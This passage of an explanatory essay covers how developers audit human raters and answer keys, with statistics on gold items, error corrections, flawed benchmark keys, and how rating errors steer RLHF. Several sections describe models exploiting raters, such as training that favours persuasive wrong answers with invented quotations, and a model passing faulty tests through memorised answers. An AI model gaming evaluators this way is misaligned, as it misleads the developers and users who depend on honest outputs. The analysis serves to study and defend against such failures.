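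| Expert adjudication of a random sample | Error rates on the model's actual outputs | Specialists' time for every new sample | Errors that experts and raters share |
| Later outcomes | Whether accepted outputs turned out well | Waiting and record-keeping | Outputs that nobody used |

If specialists charge $50 an item, 200 gold items cost $10,000, and the developer can use them with every rater. If gold items make up 5% of the work, the developer also pays for 5% of the raters' time without getting new ratings. If the developer instead had specialists adjudicate 1,000 outputs from a new version of the model every ten weeks, it would cost about $260,000 a year at the same $50 an item.

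Planting an error can be as simple as changing a date in a correct answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2011 method called programmatic gold, which makes new gold items by automatically altering items that people have already labelled. People still choose the kinds of alteration.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many natural errors a reviewer missed, a technique software engineers call error seeding. Suppose a developer plants 10 bugs in a program, and a reviewer finds 8 of them along with 20 bugs that were already there. If the reviewer catches 80% of natural bugs too, the program originally had about 25, and 5 remain. If natural bugs are harder to spot and the reviewer catches only half, the program had 40, and 20 remain. The second case is more likely after RLHF, since the errors that remain are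 mostly ones that raters missed.

Expert adjudication works well for facts but less well for preferences. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, call it the industry's usual method of quality control, but point out that careful people can legitimately prefer different answers. In their model, a careful rater's choice is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population, while a careless rater tosses a coin. If 70% of people prefer answer A, a careful rater agrees with an expert 58% of the time and a careless one 50% of the time. An 80% chance of telling them apart would require about 300 such items. If 95% of people prefer A, the careful rater agrees with the expert about 90% of the time, and ten items are enough. The paper's alternative is to check whether raters agree with themselves.

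Later outcomes have a different gap, since they can leave out work that raters rejected. Suppose raters accept 70 of 100 software changes, the developer installs those 70, and 16 of them fail. The developer learns that 23% of the accepted changes were wrong, but can't calculate the false positive rate without knowing how many of the 30 rejected changes were also wrong. Installing a few of the rejected changes in a test system would let the developer estimate that number.

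### How much fifty items can show

A rater who gets 45 of 50 gold items right scores 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for the rater's true accuracy runs from about 79% to 96%. With 450 right out of 500, the interval narrows to between 87% and 92%.

This uncertainty leads to mistakes when a developer uses the scores to decide which raters to keep. If the developer drops anyone who gets fewer than 42 of 50 right, they will drop about 6% of the raters whose true accuracy is 90% and keep about 31% of those whose true accuracy is 80%.

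The estimate of the false positive rate is even less certain, because it depends only on the wrong answers. If 10 of the 50 gold items are wrong answers and the rater accepts 2 of them, the estimated rate is 20%, with an interval from 6% to 51%. Dividing the items by type widens the intervals further.

A developer can combine the raters' verdicts to estimate error rates for the whole group. If 100 raters all judge the same 10 wrong answers, the resulting 1,000 verdicts give a precise measure of how often this group accepts those 10 answers. But another 10 might be more persuasive, so it's better to spread the 1,000 verdicts over 200 different wrong answers, although this makes individual raters' scores harder to compare.

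### From approval to correctness

Once a developer has estimated the error rates, it can run the earlier formula for approval backwards to find correctness. With *a* for approval, *c* for correctness, *s* for the true positive rate and *f* for the false positive rate, that formula is

$$a = s \times c + f \times (1 - c) = f + (s - f) \times c$$

Subtracting *f* from both sides and dividing by *s* − *f* gives

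$$c = \frac{a - f}{s - f}$$

With the earlier figures of 70% for approval, 90% for *s* and 40% for *f*, correctness is (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40), or 60%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, where it estimates the share of people who have a disease from the share who test positive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that judge other models' answers, and the arithmetic is the same for human raters.

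*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes *s* is greater than *f*. If raters accept right and wrong answers equally often, approval contains no information about correctness, and the formula divides by zero. A small difference between *s* and *f* magnifies errors. A one-point error in approval becomes a two-point error in correctness when *s* − *f* is 0.5, and a ten-point error when it is 0.1.

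Corrected rates can even be impossible. For one catalogue in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, only three of the human-labelled items were missing from the catalogue, so the judge's ability to recognise missing items was estimated from those three alone. Three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were below zero.

Even with a larger sample, the correction isn't always worth making. Suppose specialists check 200 random outputs and find that 120 are right and 80 are wrong. With the error rates from the example above, the corrected estimate is 60%, and Lee and colleagues' formula gives it a margin of about 11 points either way. The specialists' count alone also gives 60%, but with a margin of about 7 points, so the developer would do better to ignore the ratings.

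Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise than the count. A judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be more than about 85% accurate, even in the most favourable case, where half of the answers are right. None of the seven AI judges they tested on choices from Chatbot Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

The correction is more useful when the checked items are not a random sample. If a developer picks 100 right and 100 wrong answers as gold items, they can't estimate how often the model is right by counting them, but they can still estimate *s* and *f* from the raters' verdicts.

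### Combining many ratings with a few checks

If the checked sample is random, a method called prediction-powered inference makes better use of the ratings. As *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) explains, the idea is to use the checked items to measure how much the errors in a large set of cheap predictions distort an estimate, and then to adjust for the distortion. With ratings as the cheap predictions, the estimate is

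correctness in the sample + λ × (approval overall − approval in the sample)

where λ (lambda) sets how much weight the ratings get. Suppose specialists find that 62% of 200 sampled outputs are right. Raters accepted 73% of the same outputs, but only 70% of all the model's outputs. The sample therefore seems to be slightly better than the rest. With λ at 1, the developer subtracts the full 3 points and estimates correctness at 59%. With λ at 0.57, the estimate is about 60%.

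Even badly biased raters don't bias this estimate. Their approval rate on a random sample is, on average, the same as their approval rate on all outputs, so the adjustment averages zero. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that this holds for any fixed λ. The ratings affect only the estimate's precision, which a refinement called *PPI++* (2023) maximizes by choosing λ from the data.

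How much this saves depends on how accurate the raters are. If they accept 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the best λ is 0.57, and 200 checks combined with the ratings are as precise as about 280 checks alone. If they accept 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, 200 checks with the ratings are as precise as about 1,000 alone.

### When training changes the error rates

The correction formula seems to have an advantage over prediction-powered inference, which requires checking new outputs from each model. A developer could measure *s* and *f* once on a set of gold items, then apply them to every later version of the model. Lee and colleagues show that the corrected estimate stays unbiased when the new outputs are right more or less often than the gold items, provided raters still accept right answers at rate *s* and wrong answers at rate *f*.

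RLHF can break that condition, as in the earlier example where wrong answers became more persuasive but the model was right no more often.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Actual correctness | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 60% |
| Approval | 70% | 78% |
| Correctness estimated with the old rates | 60% | 76% |
| Correctness estimated with new rates | 60% | 60% |

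Correcting with the old rates produces a false gain of 16 points, twice the rise in approval, so the developer would have been less misled without the correction. A change of this size is realistic, since false positive rates rose by 18 to 24 points in the three experiments by Wen and colleagues.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting an AI judge's verdicts on two models with one shared set of error rates can make the comparison less accurate. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered multiple-choice questions with stored answers, and Mistral Large judged their responses. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

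The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. The difference between its true and false positive rates was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. PPI++, using separate checks for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval still excluded the true difference. Fiedler advises distrusting every estimate when the judge is this poor.

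Sharing a correction between models can also mislead when the judge's error rates for them look similar. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the judge's error rates for them were not clearly different, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. These results concern an AI judge, but the same arithmetic would apply to human raters whose error rates differ between models.

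A developer therefore has to repeat the audit on the new model's outputs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 40% to 60%, it needs about 97 wrong outputs from each version. If 40% of outputs are wrong, specialists would have to check about 240 randomly chosen outputs per version to find that many.

### The golden questions study

Gold items can also give raters a reason to work carefully. Liu, Cai and colleagues, who call them golden questions, model a company that can observe a rater's verdicts but not the rater's effort. The company offers base pay plus a bonus for doing well enough on the gold items. The rater then decides how hard to work by weighing the chance of the bonus against the effort it takes.

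Extra gold items prevent fewer wrongful failures than they would if raters' effort were fixed, because raters adjust their effort to the test. With fixed effort, the chance of failing a good rater would fall exponentially with the number of items. But when the test becomes more precise, a hard-working rater is almost certain to pass and can relax a little without risking the bonus. To keep effort at the desired level, the company has to move the pass mark closer to the score expected from that effort, so some good raters still fail by bad luck.

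Liu and colleagues prove that, under the best such scheme, the chance of failure falls only slightly faster than one over the square root of the number of gold items. As a rough illustration, if good raters fail 10% of the time with 25 gold items, they would fail about 4% of the time with 100, compared with about 0.01% if effort were fixed. The company's loss from not being able to observe effort shrinks at the same slow rate. Paying in proportion to the score makes that loss shrink faster, but gives the company less control over how hard raters work.

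The theory implies two criteria for choosing gold items. Their answers should be highly certain, because a wrong verdict on a disputed item doesn't show carelessness. They should also look like the other items, or raters will recognize them and be careful only on those.

To find such items, Liu and colleagues select the pairs of answers for which a reward model predicts people's preference with the most confidence. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the prediction matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs with the highest confidence. They suggest that experts could then filter the selection, which is important because a reward model that has learned the raters' habitual mistakes can favor a wrong answer with high confidence.

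The researchers tested the idea on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person chose the safer of two responses in nine tasks, two of which were gold items. They received base pay, plus a bonus of half that amount if they got both gold items right. For 45 people, the gold items looked like ordinary tasks. For the other 45, the same two items contained an instruction such as "This is an attention check question", followed by the response to select.

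| Type of gold item | Accuracy on other items, if both gold items right | Accuracy on other items, if at least one wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary task | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

In both groups, people who passed did better on the other tasks than people who didn't. Liu and colleagues conclude that the realistic gold items were better at identifying good raters, but the evidence for this is weak. The gap between people who passed and people who didn't differed by only 4.1 points between the groups, which could easily be chance with 45 people per group and seven ordinary tasks each. The experiment also doesn't show that the bonus improved anyone's work, because everyone could earn it.

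A larger limitation is that the seven ordinary tasks also had clear answers. The researchers kept only pairs for which a reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 90%. The experiment therefore shows that people who do well on some clear items tend to do well on others, but it doesn't show that they do well on difficult ones.

Items with very certain answers mainly test effort. Suppose 70% of the ordinary work is clear and 30% is hard, and all the gold items are clear:

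| Rater | Accuracy on clear items | Accuracy on hard items | Expected gold score | Accuracy on all work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful specialist | 98% | 85% | 98% | 94% |
| Careful non-specialist | 98% | 55% | 98% | 85% |
| Coin-tosser | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Easy items with known answers expose a rater who answers at random but can't separate a specialist from a non-specialist. To measure skill, a developer needs items that are hard for a rater but have a definite answer, like the reading questions Wen and colleagues used. These items take more work to prepare, and a developer can't tell from a low score whether the rater lacked skill or effort.

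### From checked items to unchecked ones

Developers audit raters to learn about the ratings that nobody has checked. They reason that if raters were right on 90% of the checked items, they are right on about 90% of the others. This inference has five premises, each open to an objection:

1. The stored verdicts are correct. But specialists make mistakes, and a rater who disagrees with a mistaken specialist loses points for being right.
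2. The scores reflect the raters' accuracy and not luck. But if every rater is 85% accurate, about 22% of them will still get at least 45 of 50 items right. A developer who keeps only those raters and expects 90% accuracy will be disappointed.
3. Raters treat checked items like any others. But they may recognise an item they have seen before or compare notes with colleagues, and Liu, Cai and colleagues warn that a small set of gold items is especially open to such attacks.
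4. The checked items resemble the unchecked ones in type and difficulty. But developers choose items whose answers they can establish, and these are often the easier ones.
5. The model's outputs stay the same. But training changes them, and can make wrong answers harder to recognise.

A developer can deal with several of these objections by spending more. After raters have judged the current model's outputs in the ordinary way, specialists can adjudicate a fresh random sample of them. This removes the risk that raters recognise the audit items, and it makes the sample representative. The developer can then estimate the raters' accuracy with ordinary statistics, though mistakes by the specialists can still distort the estimate.

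Auditing raters against known answers doesn't help with judgements that nobody can verify. If half of the raters' work is arithmetic and half is assessing research plans, a developer can audit only the arithmetic. Weighting item types differently can correct for having too few of one type in the audit sample, but not for having none.

Accuracy on tasks with known answers may carry over to tasks without them, since careful reading and a willingness to admit uncertainty help with both. A rater who misses obvious arithmetic mistakes may well miss contradictions in a research plan, so a low score is a useful warning. A high score is less informative, because the rater may have earned it by redoing each calculation. A research plan can't be checked that way, so the same rater may judge it by how confidently or how well it is written.

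A developer can test part of this inference by measuring raters on easy items, using the result to predict their accuracy on harder items whose answers specialists know, and checking how far off the prediction is. If accuracy falls sharply between the easy and hard verifiable items, there's little reason to expect it to stay high on unverifiable ones. Even if it doesn't fall, the developer is still assuming that it will carry over to unverifiable items.

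*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme and the research programme MATS, applies a similar test to language models. It examines two ways to get accurate verdicts from a model on tasks that people can't check. Easy-to-hard generalisation trains the model on easy tasks with known answers and relies on that training carrying over to hard ones. Unsupervised elicitation uses no known answers and looks for verdicts that are consistent with each other or for patterns inside the model that separate true statements from false ones.

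Both approaches had done well on standard tests. Canavan and colleagues built harder tests from data with known labels, which they hid during training. In one test, the model had to identify which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

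When a prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, almost all the methods gave verdicts that matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. The methods had found a real pattern in the data, but not the one the researchers asked for. A rater who is paid to judge accuracy but judges by length or tone instead makes the same kind of mistake.

Another test mixed mathematics solutions with claims about what governments ought to do, which have no agreed answer. An ideal method would assign high confidence to its answers on the mathematics and low confidence to those on the politics, but every method either was about equally confident on both or treated them differently for the wrong reason. One method marked all the politically liberal answers as correct, according to the accompanying post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised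 Elicitation* (March 2026).

Transfer sometimes worked surprisingly well. In one experiment, the researchers trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity while it processed statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used the classifier to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the classifier ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With the 8-billion-parameter version, it did so only 67% of the time.

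The study is only indirect evidence about human raters, who don't learn or make mistakes the way these methods do. Canavan and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their datasets are unrealistic and that they didn't test every type of method. The study is most relevant to rater audits because it found that good results on standard tests didn't predict good results on the harder ones. The researchers could measure the drop in performance only because they had the correct labels. They warn that if someone used such a method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice, it could fail without anyone knowing until the damage was done.

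## Errors in the answer key

An audit checks raters against stored answers, but people and programs produce those answers too, so the answers can also be wrong. *ASyMOB* (2025), which introduces a set of algebra problems for testing AI models, describes two simple mistakes in earlier benchmarks. One integral is rated 5 out of 5 although it contains 1/7 where the correct factor is 1/8. In the other case, the worked solution correctly ends with ½√x, but a stray comma splits the stored answer into "½" and "√x", so an automatic comparison can reject the right answer. According to studies that *ASyMOB* cites, up to 5–10% of items in existing mathematics benchmarks have labelling or formatting errors.

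### How a wrong key changes a rater's score

Suppose a developer has 1,000 yes-or-no gold items, and the key is wrong on 100 of them.

| Rater | True accuracy | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 90% |
| Makes the same 100 mistakes as the key | 90% | 100% |
| Makes 100 mistakes unrelated to the key's | 90% | 82% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |

If the pass mark is 95% and more than 5% of the key's answers are wrong, the developer drops a rater who answers every question correctly and keeps one who repeats the key's mistakes. The second rater could repeat them without cheating, perhaps because they learned the subject from the same textbook as the specialist who wrote the key.

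Unrelated mistakes do less harm. If the key is wrong on a share *e* of items and a rater's true accuracy is *a*, the rater scores

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

If the answer key's error rate *e* is 10%, the differences between raters' scores shrink by a fifth, but better raters still score higher. A developer who knows *e* can also calculate a rater's true accuracy from their score, but that calculation fails if the rater and the key share mistakes.

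Estimates of the false positive rate can be off by much more. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers are right and 50 are wrong, and the key mislabels 10% of each group. The key then lists 140 answers as wrong, of which 95 are actually right. A perfect rater accepts those 95 and appears to have a false positive rate of 68%, when the true rate is zero. When wrong answers are rare, the developer should have someone recheck every item the key lists as wrong before using it to measure raters.

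### How often keys are wrong

The best evidence on how often real answer keys are wrong comes from benchmarks for AI models. Researchers score human raters against the same kind of key, as Wen and colleagues did with their programming puzzles.

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours to solve. Expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed them for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Second reviewers checked a random subsample and found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, however, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. A month later, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The original set had 350 problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath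 Tier 4 (v1, old)*), so the changes affected 42% of them.

The two reviews may not have covered the same version of the set, but the gap between 5% and 42% is so large that the earlier reviewers probably missed many errors. A reviewer who doesn't redo a long derivation can easily overlook a small slip in it. The error rate found in an audit therefore depends partly on how thoroughly the auditors checked. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that correcting them raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models much the same. The formula above predicts this result when the key's mistakes are unrelated to the models' mistakes.

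In programming, the answer key is usually a set of tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems taken from real repairs to open-source software, and a model's repair counts as correct if it passes every test. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company later audited 138 of the 500, those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

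They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working fix that uses a different name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features missing from the description. The remaining 7 had other faults.

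The 59.4% figure applies only to problems chosen because o3 often failed them. Tests that reject correct repairs make a problem hard to solve, so this choice also selected for faulty tests. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the rate for the whole set would be 16.4%. The true rate could be higher, because some of those 362 may have tests that accept incomplete repairs, which would make the problems look easy.

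OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description does not explicitly request, and the model's written reasoning identified the software version that had introduced it. A model can pass a faulty test if it has already seen what the test requires, just as a rater can match a faulty key by sharing its mistakes.

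OpenAI therefore recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it as well. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the full set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The engineers formed their own view of each task before looking at the filter's analysis.

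People did not review the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the estimate assumes the filter missed few faults. If 10% of those tasks were also broken, the engineers' total would rise to about 40%. The engineers also found overly lenient tests in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents found them in 4.1%, which suggests this kind of fault is easier to miss. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

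A random sample avoids selection bias. *SALUS* (2026) examines BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn ordinary questions into database queries. It reviews a random sample of 200 of the 1,534 development tasks by hand and finds errors in 68, or 34%. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate across the whole set is about 28% to 41%. BIRD's maintainers had published corrections in November 2025, but these left 47 of the 68 faulty tasks unchanged.

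| Benchmark | Items reviewed | Faulty items | Rate for the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | AI-assisted review of the set, then human review | 147 of 350 | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, chosen because a model often failed them | 82 | At least 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731, chosen by a filter | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34%, if the filter missed none |
| BIRD | 200 of 1,534, chosen at random | 68 | About 34% |

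These rates come from difficult benchmarks that someone had reason to audit, and a fault in a problem or test doesn't always reverse a verdict, so a developer should not expect a third of simple gold items to be wrong. But the errors occurred even though all four sets came from specialists or working software, and reviewers had checked at least two of them before the large audits.

### Letting others challenge the key

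*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how well specialists can write an answer key for claims in long research reports by AI systems. Each specialist had PhD-level expertise and chose three reports on questions from fields in which they had published. They marked 40 claims per report as supported, inconclusive or contradicted by the scientific literature. A quarter of the claims they saw were hidden gold items. The researchers had made most of these by inserting an error into a genuine sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

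The specialists were right on only 60.8% of the hidden items. About four in five of these items were false, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored around 80%, if any kind of rejection counted. The result mainly shows that specialists miss many planted errors. Their accuracy on ordinary claims could be quite different, since only 27% of the ordinary claims in the test set were unsupported.

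The researchers then used a procedure called audit-then-score. An AI agent checks the same claims, and wherever it disagrees with the stored verdict, it must submit evidence and a written argument. A specialist compares these with the reasons already on file and changes the verdict if the agent's case is stronger. The researchers score the agent only after this review. After three rounds with increasingly capable agents, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden items had risen from 60.8% to 90.9%.

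Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an article about the same study, attributes the improvement to the change of task. An auditor compares two concrete cases, while someone labelling a claim from scratch must first find the evidence. The first round supports this explanation. The agent alone was right on about 73% of the hidden items, and the specialists reached 80% after reviewing its challenges, so they were not simply copying it. In 23 cases the agent was wrong about a claim that the specialists had judged correctly, and it misled them in 4 of these.

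However, the procedure is limited when both the specialist and the agent are wrong at first. This happened in 16 of the 143 hidden items, and the specialists corrected none of them. Later agents helped because they found more evidence.

The extra rounds took less work than the first. Specialists examined 621 claims initially but only 182 in the last round, and the three rounds of auditing took about a third of their total time. A developer with less money can audit only some of the disagreements. When Huang and colleagues simulated reviewing a random three quarters of them in each round, accuracy still reached 89.5%, compared with 76.2% when they simulated reviewing one quarter.

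### When two AI judges dispute a label

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared JEV, a cheap automatic judge, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In a subset of 990 items, at least one of the two disagreed with the stored label on 163. A member of the research team then judged those 163 items and 20 controls without seeing the labels or either AI judge's verdicts. A language model flagged some of this person's decisions for an author to settle.

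The subset included 240 answers from HaluEval, a benchmark for judging whether the supplied evidence supports an answer. Both AI judges had apparently made the same mistake on 26 of them. In 24 of those cases, the evidence did not support the stored label.

| Judge | Score on 240 answers, stored labels | Score on 240 answers, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 87.5% | 95.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.7% | 98.3% |

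Correcting the key reversed the ranking of the judges. The original difference of two answers was too small to mean much, but a developer who trusted the labels would have seen no reason to pay for GPT-6.

The re-judging sometimes supported the key. On JudgeBench, a harder benchmark where GPT-6 scored far higher than JEV by the stored labels, the two judges disagreed on 69 items. The human sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one, and could not decide on the other 11. JEV's lower score therefore reflected real mistakes, which the disagreements alone could not have shown.

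### The bias in checking only disputes

If reviewers check only the items where a system disagrees with the answer key, they miss the mistakes that the system and the key share. Their corrections therefore remove errors in the key that lower the system's score and leave those that raise it.

Suppose again that a key is wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no items, and that a challenger and a rival system each answer 90% correctly. A perfect adjudicator settles every item on which the challenger disagrees with the key. The rival's mistakes are unrelated to the key's or the challenger's.

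| Mistakes the challenger shares with the key | Errors left in the key | Challenger's new score | Rival's new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, as chance would produce | 10 | 91% | 89% |
| 50 | 50 | 95% | 86% |

When there are few shared mistakes, the bias is small and the corrected key is much better than the old one. When there are many, two equally good systems end up with scores nine points apart, even though the adjudicator made no errors. Real adjudicators also make mistakes, and a challenger that presents its own argument may persuade them to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

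A model and the answer key are likely to share mistakes when a similar model helped write the key. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a code-quality benchmark in which engineers scored 15 of 54 directories. A language model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39.

The same objection applies to some of the results in *DeepFact*. Huang and colleagues rechecked cases in which their own AI fact-checker disagreed with an older benchmark, and the fact-checker's estimated accuracy rose from 82% to 93%. This estimate could only rise or stay the same, because they did not recheck cases in which the fact-checker agreed with the old label. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates could fit the answer key to the habits of the challenger and the auditors, and they plan a new expert review whenever more than 5% of the verdicts have changed.

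A developer can estimate how many undisputed items are wrong by adding a random sample of them to the review. In the second row of the table, the challenger and the old key agree on 900 items, 50 of them wrongly. A sample of 200 of these items would contain about 11 errors, compared with two or three in the first row. A sample of 20, the number of controls Li and colleagues used, would often contain no errors at either rate.

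### What can end the regress

A corrected answer key may also contain mistakes. Adding another reviewer of the same kind helps only if that reviewer makes different mistakes. SWE-bench Verified shows that three experts can approve a faulty problem.

Checking an answer with a different method is more informative than repeating the same one. If one mathematician derives a number and another reaches the same number by a computer search, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because they could have reached so many wrong numbers. Agreement on a yes-or-no question is weaker evidence, since two people who are both wrong must give the same answer. Neither kind of agreement helps if the question is ambiguous and both people misread it in the same way.

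Checking work by computer removes human judgement from one part of the process. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which software verifies each step. This settles whether the proof is valid, but someone still has to translate the original problem into Lean correctly. For a newer benchmark of 68 problems, Epoch AI took 50 translations from an existing project and had AI write the other 18. Its staff reviewed them but warn that they are not Lean experts and that errors may remain. Software tests have the same weakness. In the case of `get_annotation`, the computer ran the tests correctly, but they checked for the wrong thing.

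Inviting outsiders to report errors brings in people with different knowledge. Epoch AI runs an error-bounty programme, and Huang and colleagues publish the reasons for each verdict so that others can contest them. But a developer whose model loses points for a correct answer has more reason to report the error than one whose model gains points for a wrong answer. Open challenges can therefore favour participants, much as checking only disputes does.

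Answer keys based on real outcomes, such as whether a bridge stood or fell, depend least on the opinion of whoever wrote them. Someone still has to record the outcome and decide how it bears on the original judgement. In the forecasting study by Turtel and colleagues, a language model did this by reading the news.

An answer key only needs to be accurate enough for the comparison at hand. On yes-or-no items, a key that is wrong on a share *e* of the items can change the gap between two raters' scores by at most 2*e*, even if one rater shares all its mistakes. A key with 10% errors can reverse the order of two raters whose true accuracies are less than 20 points apart. To be sure of correctly ranking raters who are 96% and 98% accurate, a developer needs a key that is wrong on less than 1% of the items. If a slower, independent check of 300 random items is itself correct and finds no errors,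 the developer can be about 95% confident that the key meets this standard.

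## Which rating errors training tolerates

Developers train on ratings they know are partly wrong, and their models often improve anyway. Some errors only slow training down, while others teach the model to make the mistakes that raters miss. An average error rate doesn't show which kind of error the ratings contain.

### Errors that have nothing to do with content

Suppose raters accept every right output with probability *s* and every wrong output with probability *f*, whatever else the output contains. A policy that is right on a share *c* of its outputs then earns an average reward of

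$$f + (s - f) \times c$$

which is the earlier formula for approval. As long as *s* is greater than *f*, the policy can raise its average reward only by being right more often. With perfect raters, a right output would earn a full point more than a wrong one. Errors shrink this lead to *s* − *f*.

If a rater accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, right answers have a lead of 0.5. When the rater judges one right and one wrong answer, they will accept only the right one 54% of the time and only the wrong one 4% of the time. In the other 42% of cases, both answers get the same verdict and the policy learns nothing from the pair. The errors reduce how much information each rating carries, but right answers still get higher ratings on average.

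Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how fast a policy learns from such verdicts. They study group relative policy optimisation, a common algorithm in which the policy attempts each problem several times and learns from the attempts that score above the group's average. If *p* is the share of wrong attempts, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{s - f}{\sigma} \, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

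where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong attempts die out if *s* is greater than *f* and take over if it is smaller. For a policy that is right 60% of the time, error rates like those above make learning about half as fast as perfect verdicts would. Rad and colleagues confirmed the turning point by adding random errors to the tests for Python programs.

They conclude that such errors change how fast a policy improves but not where it ends up. This holds for unlimited training with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, but RLHF usually includes that penalty. The objective given earlier, with its penalty weight τ, has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each output by $e^{r/\tau}$, where *r* is the output's expected reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The ratio of right to wrong outputs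 is therefore

$$\text{starting ratio} \times e^{(s-f)/\tau}$$

Halving *s* − *f* has the same effect as doubling the penalty τ. If the starting model is right 60% of the time and τ is 0.5, training on perfect ratings raises its accuracy to 92%, while training on ratings with *s* − *f* = 0.5 raises it to 80%. A developer could compensate by halving τ, but this is safe only if the errors are unrelated to content.

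### One persuasive kind of wrong answer

Now suppose raters accept 70% of right answers and 10% of most wrong answers, but 75% of one persuasive kind, such as answers with an invented quotation. If this kind makes up 5% of the wrong answers, the average false positive rate is

$$0.95 \times 10\% + 0.05 \times 75\% \approx 13\%$$

By the averages, right answers lead by 57 points. Yet the highest expected reward, 0.75, goes to the persuasive wrong answer.

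The exact solution gives the result of training on these ratings when the starting model is right 60% of the time. For comparison, the last column assumes raters with the same average rates who accept every kind of wrong answer equally often.

| Penalty τ | Right | Persuasive but wrong | Other wrong | Approval | Right, if errors ignore content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 2% | 38% | 47% | 60% |
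| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | Under 1% | 70% | Over 99% |
| 0.02 | 71% | 29% | 0% | 71% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 17% | 83% | 0% | 74% | 100% |

Mild training removes the ordinary mistakes, and correctness rises to 95%. With a weaker penalty, persuasive wrong answers replace right ones while approval keeps rising. A developer who lowers τ to make up for noisy ratings gets the results further down this table. The false positive rate is already 73% at a penalty of 0.1, because nearly all the remaining wrong answers are persuasive.

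The example assumes the model can find a persuasive wrong answer to any question. On the other hand, it understates the problem for questions the model can't answer correctly. For those questions, raters only have to accept a persuasive answer more often than other wrong answers. If they accept it 20% of the time and the others 10% of the time, training will still favour it.

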